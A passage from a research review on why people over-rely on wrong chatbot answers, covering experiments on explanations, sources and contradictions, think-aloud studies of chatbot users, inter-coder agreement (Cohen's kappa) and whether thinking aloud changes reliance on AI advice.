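| Right | Sources | 73.4% | 73.4% | 5.50 | 28.2% |
| Right | Both | 79.9% | 79.9% | 5.83 | 25.0% |
| Wrong | Nothing | 78.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | – |
| Wrong | Explanation | 82.8% | 17.2% | 5.47 | – |
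| Wrong | Sources | 68.2% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 27.9% |
| Wrong | Both | 76.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 22.1% |

When answers came with no explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because of how the researchers had chosen the questions. They wanted facts that few people know, so they took 32 questions based on two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. The wrong answer to these questions usually sounds more plausible than the right one. For example, gorillas and humans have similar numbers of hairs per square inch, but many people would guess that a gorilla has at least twice as many.

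The 78.2% therefore overstates how often Theta misled participants. More than half of the pilot group had chosen the wrong answer to these questions without any help, so Theta's bare statement can account for less than 30 percentage points of that agreement. The other participants who agreed would probably have been wrong anyway, although Theta may have made them more confident.

### Explanations

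An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta. For right answers without sources, it raised agreement by 11 percentage points, multiplying the odds by about 1.8 (regression coefficient 0.60, p = .002). It also raised confidence by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale and cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

The evidence that explanations increase overreliance is weaker than the evidence that they increase agreement in general. For wrong answers, an explanation raised agreement by 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with them. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about −2 to 11 and 2 to 16, respectively. Both changes are in the direction Kim and colleagues describe, but an explanation may do less harm when a wrong answer already sounds plausible, because most people accept such an answer without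 one.

Adding an explanation also lengthened the reply from one sentence to around 100 words, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the reasons or just to the length and fluency.

Later studies leave the size of the problem uncertain. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to check. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. The figure was 58.0% for those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and 46.9% for those who saw arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 4 and 7 points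 could easily be due to chance. Acceptance of right answers rose more with the supporting explanation, from 60.4% to 74.0%.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against a document. People worked faster with passages retrieved from the document than with the full text, and the quality of their work was similar. They were also fast with a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, but they trusted the explanation too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this worse.

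### Sources

Of the two added features, only sources helped people reject wrong answers. When answers had no explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, which was not significant by itself. The difference between the two effects was significant (interaction coefficient −0.83, p = .002), so Kim and colleagues concluded that sources encourage people to rely on Theta when it is right and not when it is wrong. Still, about two-thirds of participants accepted the wrong answer when generally accurate sources were listed beneath it.

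Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, accuracy was only 37.0% even among those who clicked, compared with 24.2% among those who had sources but did not click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap between the first two figures may partly reflect who was more careful.

A little under half of the overall gain in accuracy on wrong answers came from cases where people didn't click any links. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the sources in Kim and colleagues' study may have helped more by seeming credible than through the information behind the links. But a credible link should also make a wrong answer more convincing, so credibility can't easily explain why people rejected wrong answers more often.

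The visible web addresses offer another explanation. Theta wrongly answered that human eyes do not have more than a million moving parts, but the address of one source beneath the answer contained the words "over 2 million working parts". Another wrong answer named the platypus as the only mammal that does not bear live young, and one of its links contained a question asking for an example of such a mammal. Readers could find a hint or even the answer without clicking, so a record of clicks would not show that they had.

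These sources were real and relevant, but a chatbot's citations may not be. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results to 4,927 US adults in a preregistered experiment. Reference links raised trust in the results, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations increased trust, though people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Both studies measured trust through ratings, so they do not show how many people would have given a wrong answer. But the results suggest that sources are unlikely to reduce overreliance when they contain nothing that could correct the reader.

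The confidence ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. Sources raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.95 points when Theta was right and by 0.51 when it was wrong. Sources seem to reassure readers even when they are bad and don't inform them.

Doctors may be reassured in the same way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians assessing written cases can rely on a displayed citation instead of checking. This finding rests on few decisions, and no physician worked without citations, so the study cannot isolate the effect of citations.

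Showing readers the evidence itself looks more promising than adding links. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the AI's output. They considered this evidence more important than anything else, whether or not they also had an explanation. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window with the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about data. Compared with people given no explanation, people with these citations tended to rate right claims as more accurate and wrong claims as less accurate. For wrong claims, the citations also worked better than showing the underlying code, perhaps because the code was harder to follow.

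### Contradictions

Kim and colleagues found contradictions, which they had not planted, in 3 of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right ones. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also included populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = .002). They agreed about 73% of the time when a wrong answer had no explanation, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining.

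This comparison has two weaknesses. First, it compares three questions with nine others, and people may have found the wrong answers to those three less plausible to begin with. Second, the contradictory explanations contained facts that pointed to the right answer. A reader who worked out Brazil's share of the population could have corrected Theta by arithmetic, without judging how reliable it was in general.

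Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed the first weakness by writing contradictions into the replies. The team, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, reused its questions and the Theta format with 604 new participants in August 2025. For each question they prepared right and wrong answers, each with a consistent and a contradictory explanation. Agreement was 85.2% with consistent explanations and 62.3% with contradictory ones, a larger gap than in the original experiment.

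But a contradiction can also make people reject a right answer. One of the new replies correctly stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that Jamaica had banned diving there. If contradictions reduce agreement with right and wrong answers equally, and half the answers are right, overall accuracy will not change. Chen and colleagues report an effect on accuracy in their main text but none in their appendix, so it is unclear whether participants became better at telling right from wrong or just more suspicious.

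Most participants also watched a short video beforehand that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos made no significant difference to agreement overall. However, people who saw the machine video agreed with contradictory replies only 57.1% of the time, which suggests that a general warning about what a model is can make readers respond more strongly to visible errors.

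### Causes that nobody mentioned

The think-aloud study gave Kim and colleagues features to test that they might not have chosen from the literature alone, and the experiment showed that some of them change people's answers. Such an experiment can test the causes that participants talked about, but it can't reveal ones that nobody mentioned, perhaps because nobody noticed them. People may also name an influence that had little effect. In the experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources. Yet among replies without explanations, overall agreement was about 73% without sources and 71% with them.

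People's prior beliefs are one cause outside the three hypotheses. The 11-point difference between bare wrong answers and bare right ones was as large as the effect of any feature the researchers varied, and it appeared only because of how they had selected the questions. Tone and length could have similar effects, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

The think-aloud study also had no control group that worked in silence. Its participants checked sources in 63.8% of the tasks where ChatGPT provided them, compared with 25.8% in the experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud may change behaviour. But the studies also differed in other ways, including the presence of an interviewer and the list of suggested prompts, so the gap doesn't show whether talking itself made people more careful.

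Participants in the experiment saw one fixed reply per question and could write a follow-up question but never received an answer. This kept the replies identical for everyone who saw the same version, but it meant that nobody could catch ChatGPT changing its answer between messages, as the participant with the Tesla question had done. The only contradictions the experiment covered were those within a single reply.

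The experiment also did not record what participants believed before they read Theta's reply. Asking them to answer first without help, as part of ChatBench did, would have distinguished people whom Theta misled from people who were already wrong.

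## Researchers thinking aloud while using chatbots for their own work

Kim and colleagues knew when an answer was wrong because they chose the questions in their studies, but they could not see how people treat answers they need for their own work. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics think aloud while using chatbots for research they had already planned. The participants showed habits that a quiz is unlikely to bring out, such as waiting until they wrote the paper to check an answer. But the researchers had no answer key, so their results leave out any error that both the participant and the observer missed.

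### Thirty minutes of planned work

The participants were 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers in fields ranging from law to games studies. Before the session, each suggested two or three tasks they already planned to do with a language model. The study excluded programming, translation and creative writing so that the tasks would give people something to verify. Participants completed 19 tasks, including searches for papers, summaries of papers and questions about unfamiliar methods. They chose their own tools, and 11 used ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

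Each one-hour session took place over Zoom. The participant worked and thought aloud for 30 minutes, while an observer occasionally asked what they were doing and why. A short questionnaire and a 15-minute interview followed. The study team recorded the sound and the screen so they could compare a remark with the text that prompted it.

They told participants that the study was about how people look for information with language models, and revealed their interest in verification only during the interview. People probably check more when they know an observer is watching for it. The observer may have weakened this precaution by asking participants for their reasons.

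### A label, a missing topic and a quotation

One participant, P7, was looking for papers on storytelling in participatory design, in which the people who will use a product help design it. He used ConsensusGPT, a version of ChatGPT that retrieves papers from the academic search site Consensus. ConsensusGPT described one paper as a "study", but P7 distrusted the chatbot and opened the paper's page on Consensus. The site wrongly labelled the paper a systematic review (a methodical survey of all the research on a question). P7 believed the label and discarded the paper because he did not want systematic reviews.

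P7 formed his false belief while checking. The chatbot's description was vague but correct, so this was not strictly a point of misunderstanding. A researcher with only the chat log would have seen an accurate reply and no reason for rejecting the paper. Visani Scozzi and colleagues do not explain why he trusted the site more than the chatbot. Perhaps the label looked like a catalogue entry, which people seldom question. He was also unlikely to discover the mistake later, since he had no reason to return to a paper he had ruled out.

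In the same search, P7 noticed that the chatbot's second reply did not focus on storytelling. He went back to his first prompt, found it contained the word "narratives" and briefly wondered whether he had caused the problem. Then he saw that the first reply had mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph but had not really suggested papers about it. Since that reply, he had assumed the chatbot was looking for the right papers.

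His remarks show when he discovered the misunderstanding but not when it began, because he said nothing about it at the time. The researchers could trace it to the previous reply, where it probably began, only because they had the text of both replies.

In the third episode, P13, a data scientist, was using ChatGPT to summarise a paper. Chatbots had given her inaccurate quotations before, so she looked up one that seemed slightly off. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph and decided that it was correct. She did not check an earlier quotation or the next two.

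Visani Scozzi and colleagues conclude that a successful check can create a "state of trust" that discourages further checks. This plausibly explains why the participant didn't check the later quotations, but not why she skipped the earlier one, before any check had succeeded. She may have cared less about the quotations she skipped. The check should also have reassured her less than it did, because the quotation she checked combined two sentences and so was not verbatim. The researchers do not report whether the unchecked quotations were accurate, so we can't tell whether her trust misled her.

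### The illusion of relevance

The storytelling search produced what Visani Scozzi and colleagues call an "illusion of relevance". A reply seems relevant because its first paragraph restates the request or its sources have promising titles, but the rest deals with something else. One participant asked about a particular impairment, and the reply mentioned it at the top but then gave results for blind people. Another participant said she could not tell whether a paper with a relevant title answered her question until she had checked the paper.

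The researchers explain the illusion through the conventions of human conversation. When a person repeats a question before answering it, the listener can correct them and can expect the answer to fit the repeated question. A chatbot restates the question and continues without waiting for a correction, and its answer may not fit the restated question. Some participants had learned to work around this. One ignored the first paragraph of replies, and two started new chats to keep the model from confusing their prompts.

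Even people who noticed the illusion lost time to it, because they often searched their own prompts for the mistake first. Someone who never noticed it would have kept working, and unless the observer spotted the mismatch, the transcript would look like that of a satisfied user with a good answer. The study therefore can't show how often people are fooled. It also doesn't establish that the opening paragraph causes the illusion, which would require an experiment comparing replies with and without an opening paragraph.

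### What started and stopped a check

Participants often checked a reply when it clashed with something they knew. Those summarising papers became suspicious when the wording did not sound like the authors' or when the chatbot had merged two items from a list. Participants also checked bold claims that had no references. Three people noticed that a long reply cited at most five sources in the text but listed many more at the end, 33 in one case. Two investigated, but the third, who had supplied the paper herself, did not.

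Participants' own knowledge could also make a check seem unnecessary. They accepted some replies because they recognised an author or a concept. P10 saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" where the paper meant GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, but let it pass because the difference did not matter to her. She did check a vague phrase about "prior research", because she needed to know where the paper's data had come from. Six participants in all noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further.

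Those six cases show what thinking aloud can add to a log. Someone scoring only whether P10 corrected the reply would count this as an accepted error, but she was not misled about the model's name. She had decided that correcting it wasn't worth the trouble.

People with little knowledge of a topic behaved less consistently. P11 once asked for sources because she did not know the field, but another time she said she had never heard of the term "participatory impact" and concluded that it was therefore useful. P12 admitted to accepting answers that sounded plausible. References in an academic format reassured one participant but made another wary because she had seen invented ones before.

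Nine participants said outright that they did not trust language models, although they all used them. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their research, such as for a paper or thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this later check may never happen, and a 30-minute session cannot show whether it did. Participants may also have described what a careful academic should do, so their statements about checking are weaker evidence than the checks they made on screen.

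### Health questions on Google, ChatGPT and Alexa

For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) interviewed 27 people aged 19 to 80 in the northeastern United States in the summer and autumn of 2024. They found the participants through loose acquaintances. Each participant researched an assigned question, whether the plant St John's wort is effective against depression, and a question from their own life, such as how to treat a jellyfish sting or whether to take statins.

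Participants first described how they would look for each answer. They then searched on Google, asked ChatGPT (usually version 3.5) and tried Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in that order. The interviewers asked them to narrate what they were doing and to say whether they trusted the information and would use it. The personal questions produced many of the most detailed and passionate responses, and Wardle and colleagues recommend that other researchers let people bring their own questions.

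Participants judged credibility largely by sources. Almost all said it was important to cite sources, and two-thirds were concerned that ChatGPT did not cite them. They tended to trust government websites, hospitals, universities and anything that referred to studies.

About half also mentioned familiarity. One trusted an answer because "it's echoing what I saw already". The order of the searches encouraged this, because everyone had asked Google the same question before asking ChatGPT. Two matching answers may come from the same web pages, in which case the second adds no independent support. Wardle and colleagues link the remarks to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more readily if they have heard it before, even when it is false.

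People used tools they distrusted. Fifteen of the 27 participants reported using information from AI tools if it helped them investigate further, such as by suggesting keywords for a Google search. Participants liked ChatGPT's clear, quick summaries even when they doubted its accuracy. Trust ratings would therefore be a poor guide to how much a chatbot influenced what they looked for next.

Shortly after the study's interviews began, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that its Gemini model writes at the top of the search results page. About a third of the participants commented on them, and five said they skipped them. The researchers did not record participants' screens, so they can't tell whether those who didn't mention the overviews had ignored them, read them silently or never received one.

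Google and OpenAI later added source links to AI Overviews and ChatGPT, which addressed the participants' most frequent complaint. Wardle and colleagues expect that people interviewed about sources would now say very different things. They might well express more trust, but they would not necessarily judge answers better. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links raised people's confidence in their answers even when the AI was wrong.

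### Turning talk into data

To compare what people say, researchers transcribe the recording, divide the transcript into segments and give each segment a code, a label such as "doubts the answer". The size of the segments affects the result. When P13 checked her quotation, she said that it seemed "a little bit outside", looked for it and concluded "So it's correct". Coding each sentence separately would record a doubt followed by an acceptance, but a single code for the whole episode might record only a successful check.

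*Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026) lists possible units of analysis, from a single proposition to a whole activity. *A Multimodal Analysis of Online Information Foraging in Health-Related Topics* divided think-aloud transcripts by sentence to find the features that made a web page seem credible. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), a study of students using tutoring software, grouped everything a student said between one logged action and the next. This grouping would also suit a chatbot study, because it would keep together whatever the user said between receiving a reply and sending the next prompt.

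People are often silent as they read, so researchers may code actions as well as speech. *Observing Without Doing* (2025) divided videos of 14 students into short segments and recorded when the students were prompting a language model, reading its reply, copying its code or working that code into their own. Visani Scozzi and colleagues added descriptions of actions and screenshots to their transcripts. They also revised their categories as they went, splitting "checking a source" into checking that the source existed and checking that it was reputable.

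The first author did that coding, and all three authors discussed and refined the codes. In the health study, the three interviewers drafted codes independently, combined them into a list of 34 and applied the list to every transcript. Neither team reports a measure of agreement between coders.

*Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) says that qualitative researchers often debate how, and even whether, to establish reliability. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which analysed 919 publications citing that paper, finds that tensions between interpretation and measurement persist. A researcher developing a concept such as the illusion of relevance may gain more from discussion than from a reliability score. But a claim that a participant held a particular false belief is factual, and a second coder who had not heard the first coder's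 interpretation could check whether the recording supports it.

### Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two coders agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of segments on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance if each had used the code just as often but at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

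In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning Think-Aloud Protocol*, Ren, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded students thinking aloud while learning maths or biology, then compared language models' codes with those of human coders. One code marked statements in which a student recognised that they did not understand something. As a worked example, the table gives the paper's counts for how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human coders applied this code to 50 maths statements.

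| | Claude: code present | Claude: code absent |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: code present | 24 | 1 |
| Humans: code absent | 3 | 22 |

The humans and Claude agreed on 46 of the 50 statements, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.92. The humans applied the code to 50% of the statements and Claude to 54%. By chance, both would have applied it to 27% (0.50 × 0.54) and both would have not applied it to 23% (0.50 × 0.46), so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.84.

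For biology, Claude and the humans agreed that the code was present in five statements and absent from 21. They agreed on 52% of the statements, but chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, so kappa is only 0.04.

Kappa is especially useful for rare remarks, which may matter most in a study of misleading answers. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 segments as expressing disbelief, but never the same segment. Their 90% agreement sounds high, but it comes entirely from segments that both left blank. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero.

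Agreement between coders varies with the difficulty of the codes. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* reports a kappa of 0.85 among four researchers who all coded the same fifth of the think-aloud responses. Ren and colleagues' human coders, who chose from more than 50 codes, reached 0.65 for maths and 0.66 for biology. Researchers commonly call values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". But high agreement doesn't make a code correct, since two coders may both interpret "okay" as acceptance when the participant meant only that she had finished reading.

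### Language models as coders

Think-aloud studies are usually small, partly because coding transcripts by hand is slow. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and language models turned each transcript into a map of the calculations the player had tried.

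Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, taking an average of just over eight hours per person. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74. All seven models the team tested agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, though the results of the best three overlapped considerably with the humans' results.

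In the game, software could detect an impossible calculation in a model's map and prompt the model to correct it. Most conversations with chatbots don't allow this kind of check. For example, no such test can establish whether "right, that makes sense" expresses a belief. Automation also can't recover thoughts that people never voiced. Wurgaft and colleagues excluded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant, although their software had reminded quiet participants to speak.

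Ren and colleagues tested models on judgements closer to those a chatbot study would need. Averaged over six codes and three models released in 2024, accuracy was 78% for maths and 56% for biology. Guessing would have given 50%, because the code was present in half of the statements. In maths, students used phrases such as "I'm confused" when they were lost, whereas in biology they mixed uncertainty with reasoning about the subject, as in "I'm guessing from the example they have here". Adding a description of the task or course to the models' instructions did not help.

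A chatbot user's doubts would probably be more like the biology statements than the maths ones. P13, for instance, did not say she distrusted her quotation until she had finished checking it. Some of the models' apparent errors may also be due to the human labels, since the coders did not always agree on them.

Newer models have done better on text from chats, though their results depend on the codes. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models labelled 198 transcripts of users putting pressure on chatbots, and their kappas with the author's labels ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. With an earlier set of rules, the same models reached only 0.68 to 0.81. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to code students' prompts. Its agreement with human coders was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa,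 compared with 0.98 between the humans. On a second set of codes, about similarities between pieces of program code, agreement was too low to be useful. Neither study used think-aloud recordings, in which people break off, mumble and refer to things on the screen that are missing from the transcript.

Researchers can also test a model's codes against participants' instructions or choices instead of a human coder's opinion. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* asked people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, and told some of them which strategy to use. Language models' ratings of the transcripts reflected the change in strategy. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* analysed 44,038 transcripts of people making risky choices and found that language models could predict the choices better than classic psychological models.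 A chatbot study could similarly check whether a code for "accepts the answer" predicts what the participant later writes down or says in reply to a belief probe.

### Realism and the missing answer key

Assigned tasks make errors easy to count, because researchers can establish the right answers in advance. In the think-aloud study for *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, five people looked at prepared claims, each with an AI system's prediction of whether it was true. Visani Scozzi and colleagues, however, have no count of the wrong statements or of how many of them participants believed.

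They describe only errors that someone noticed, such as invented references, links to the wrong page and the false label on P7's paper. The results were more likely to include an error if it contradicted something the participant knew or if the observer could recognise it. The researchers work in computing, while their participants asked about subjects including law, finance and psychology. Both the participant and the observer could have missed a plausible but mistaken statement about finance, and errors of that kind are the most likely to leave a lasting false belief.

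Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the observer missed most quick decisions not to check a reply, and could see only those that participants made consciously and mentioned. The factors identified in the study therefore explain deliberate choices better than they explain moments when it never occurred to someone to doubt a reply.

Natural sessions also include unplanned faults. At one point, ConsensusGPT gave P7 a choice between two replies, both empty because it was waiting for permission to retrieve results from Consensus. He picked one at random. Such faults are part of ordinary use, but this one may have affected how he treated later replies, and his reaction can't be compared with anyone else's because no other participant had the same problem.

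The health study assigned its question, but it was still hard to score whether participants reached the truth. Wardle and colleagues chose St John's wort because the science was unsettled and different tools might give contradictory evidence, which made it a good topic for comparing how people weigh sources. They also have no recordings of the replies, so a doctor could not now go through the sessions and mark the errors.

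The academics' screen recordings do allow this kind of review. A tax lawyer or a statistician could watch a session from their own field, mark each false statement and note whether the participant questioned it, repeated it or said nothing about it. Participants would keep their own tasks and tools, and the researchers could count errors whether or not anyone noticed them at the time. The review would be expensive, because 16 people working on 19 tasks might need almost as many specialists. Some tasks would still have no answer key, since an expert can say whether a cited paper exists but not always whether an idea for a research proposal is good.

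## Does thinking aloud make people rely less on AI advice?

People who think aloud may question an answer they would have accepted in silence. If so, think-aloud studies underestimate overreliance and record doubts that ordinary users never have. Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study could not test this, because it had no silent group. No published experiment seems to have given the same AI advice to people thinking aloud and people working silently, and compared how often they accept its mistakes. The suspicion that talking matters comes mainly from a 2020 study of a simulated AI that judged how fatty a meal was.

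### Example photos and lists of ingredients

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two shortcuts in research on AI explanations. Researchers often ask people to predict what an AI will decide, instead of having them make decisions with its help. They also ask people which system they trust or prefer, instead of measuring how well people perform with each one.

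The team prepared 24 photos of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was wrong about six of them. Each judgement came with one of two kinds of explanation. An inductive explanation showed four photos of plates that the AI treated as similar, from which people could draw their own conclusion. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Each participant saw 12 plates with each kind of explanation.

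In the first online experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the plates themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations. The team then invited 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the second task in person while thinking aloud. The table shows the share of each group that favoured the example photos over the lists of ingredients.

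| | Predicting the AI's answer, online (183 people) | Judging the food with the AI, online (65 people) | Judging the food with the AI, aloud (11 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the photos | 62% | 37% | 73% (8 people) |
| Trusted the photos more | 58% | 35% | 82% (9 people) |

Most people who judged the food online (63%) preferred the lists. The people who did the same task aloud mostly preferred the photos, as had the people who predicted the AI's answers.

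Buçinca and colleagues explained this by the effort each task required. People had to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but when judging a plate of food they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Having to talk may have made the 11 participants study the explanations. The team suggested that thinking aloud, a standard way to evaluate interfaces, may be a form of cognitive forcing.

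The second online experiment is some evidence that effort affects overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with photos and 48% with lists, even though most of them preferred the lists. The questions had only two possible answers, so everyone who answered wrongly gave the same answer as the AI. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to examine and trusted the AI instead. But people would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, since a group of 18 people who had no AI got only 46% of the questions right.

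### What eight people out of eleven can show

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference in preferences. If 37% of all users preferred the photos, the probability that at least 8 of 11 would do so is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.37^k × 0.63^(11 − k), for k from 8 to 11

which comes to about 1.8%. The 37% is itself an estimate from 65 people, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 3%.

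But even if the difference between the groups is real, thinking aloud may not have caused it. The online participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who spent about ten minutes on the task. The in-person participants were aged 23 to 29, came to a laboratory and knew that they would discuss the AI in an interview. Graduate students may like drawing their own conclusions from examples, and people may read more carefully when a researcher is in the room. Buçinca and colleagues also hadn't planned to test the effect of thinking aloud. They had expected the in-person results to match the online ones, and proposed cognitive forcing as an explanation after the results differed.

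Talking may not have reduced overreliance, even if it did change people's preferences. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often the 11 in-person participants accepted wrong recommendations. They do mention that many of the 11 said photos made errors easier to spot, yet agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they came with photos. Online participants had accepted fewer wrong recommendations with photos. The in-person group may have looked harder at the photos and still found them convincing, perhaps because a wrong match looked close enough.

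### Thinking aloud without an AI

Psychologists have compared thinking aloud with working silently in many other tasks. In a 1989 experiment, Russo and colleagues had 24 students do mental addition, anagrams, pattern puzzles and choices between gambles. In a typical gamble, a student had to decide whether a 32% chance of $6.90 was worth more than a 54% chance of $4.30. The second is worth slightly more on average ($2.32 versus $2.21). Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. Averaged over the four tasks, it had no significant effect.

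Each of those figures comes from only six people, though each person solved 45 problems. Russo and colleagues offer a possible reason for each change. Adding three three-digit numbers in one's head already fills short-term memory, so talking may make people forget a digit. With the gambles, students could save effort by estimating, but they may have multiplied properly because a researcher would hear their mistakes. This second reason could easily apply to AI advice, since accepting an answer without checking it also saves effort, and people may not want others to see them do it.

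The largest review of such comparisons is *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies. Ericsson had helped devise the theory it tested. In the 47 studies of plain think-aloud, with 1,995 participants, the average correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Talking did make people slower. In 27 other studies, with 875 participants, people also had to explain their thoughts, and they performed better than people who worked in silence.

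The size of that improvement is less clear. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) report in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* that explaining accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. This would be a very large effect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49, but they may have misread a correlation of 0.24, which would account for only about 6%. Explaining also doesn't always help. They describe a simulation of fighting a forest fire in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who said nothing.

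Plain think-aloud has an average effect of zero, but results vary widely between experiments. In an experiment by Fox and Charness (2010), reviewed in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. Younger adults gained nothing, and neither age group improved on three other tasks. Fox and Charness found no evidence for their suspicion that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information.

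Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, found instead that thinking aloud lowered accuracy. Sixty students interpreted six line graphs, and those who thought aloud got fewer right than those who studied each graph in silence and then reported what they had understood (p = .005). Some of this gap may come from the scoring. An interpretation counted as wrong if it contained a mistake that the student never corrected, and people who talk throughout have more chances to make one.

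A recent and much larger comparison found a smaller difference. Wurgaft and colleagues, who recorded 640 people solving number puzzles aloud, also had 60 people solve some of the same puzzles without being asked to talk. The talkers solved 49% and the others 53%, which was not quite a significant difference (p = .067). The talkers took about seven seconds longer per puzzle, but both groups found the same puzzles hard. This is the closest thing to a current test of reactivity in a reasoning task, but participants received no advice, so it did not test whether thinking aloud makes people less likely to accept an adviser's mistakes.

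Interruptions can also change the effect of talking. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people play a code-breaking game like Mastermind, half of them aloud, while small tasks interrupted them. Overall, talking had no significant effect on how many codes people broke. But when a visual signal alone announced the interruptions, people who talked broke 63% of the codes and the others broke 39%. With a sound, or with both signals, talking made almost no difference. Time pressure made the game much harder but didn't change the effect of talking. The researchers couldn't convincingly explain the whole pattern, and with 16 people in each group, the study needs repeating.

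Fox and colleagues' average effect of zero applies only to people who report their thoughts without explaining them. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, many researchers who test websites and software commonly ask users about their feelings and reasons too, and several experiments have found that this looser method changes what users do. The chatbot studies are often closer to this method. Kim and colleagues' interviewer asked what would make participants more confident, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues' observer asked them why they were doing things. Fox and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that thinking aloud left behaviour unchanged in those sessions.

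### Why accuracy can stay the same while overreliance falls

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of overreliance. When a question has two possible answers, someone with an AI adviser is right when she agrees with good advice or rejects bad advice:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Here r is the share of the AI's answers that are right, a is how often people agree with right answers, and b, the overreliance rate, is how often they agree with wrong ones.

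Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and people working in silence agree with 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 70%. If thinking aloud cut agreement with wrong answers to 50% and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise only to 72.5%, because a quarter of the answers are wrong. A small study would miss a gain of that size. If thinking aloud also lowered agreement with right answers to about 77%, accuracy would not change, even though overreliance had fallen by ten percentage points.

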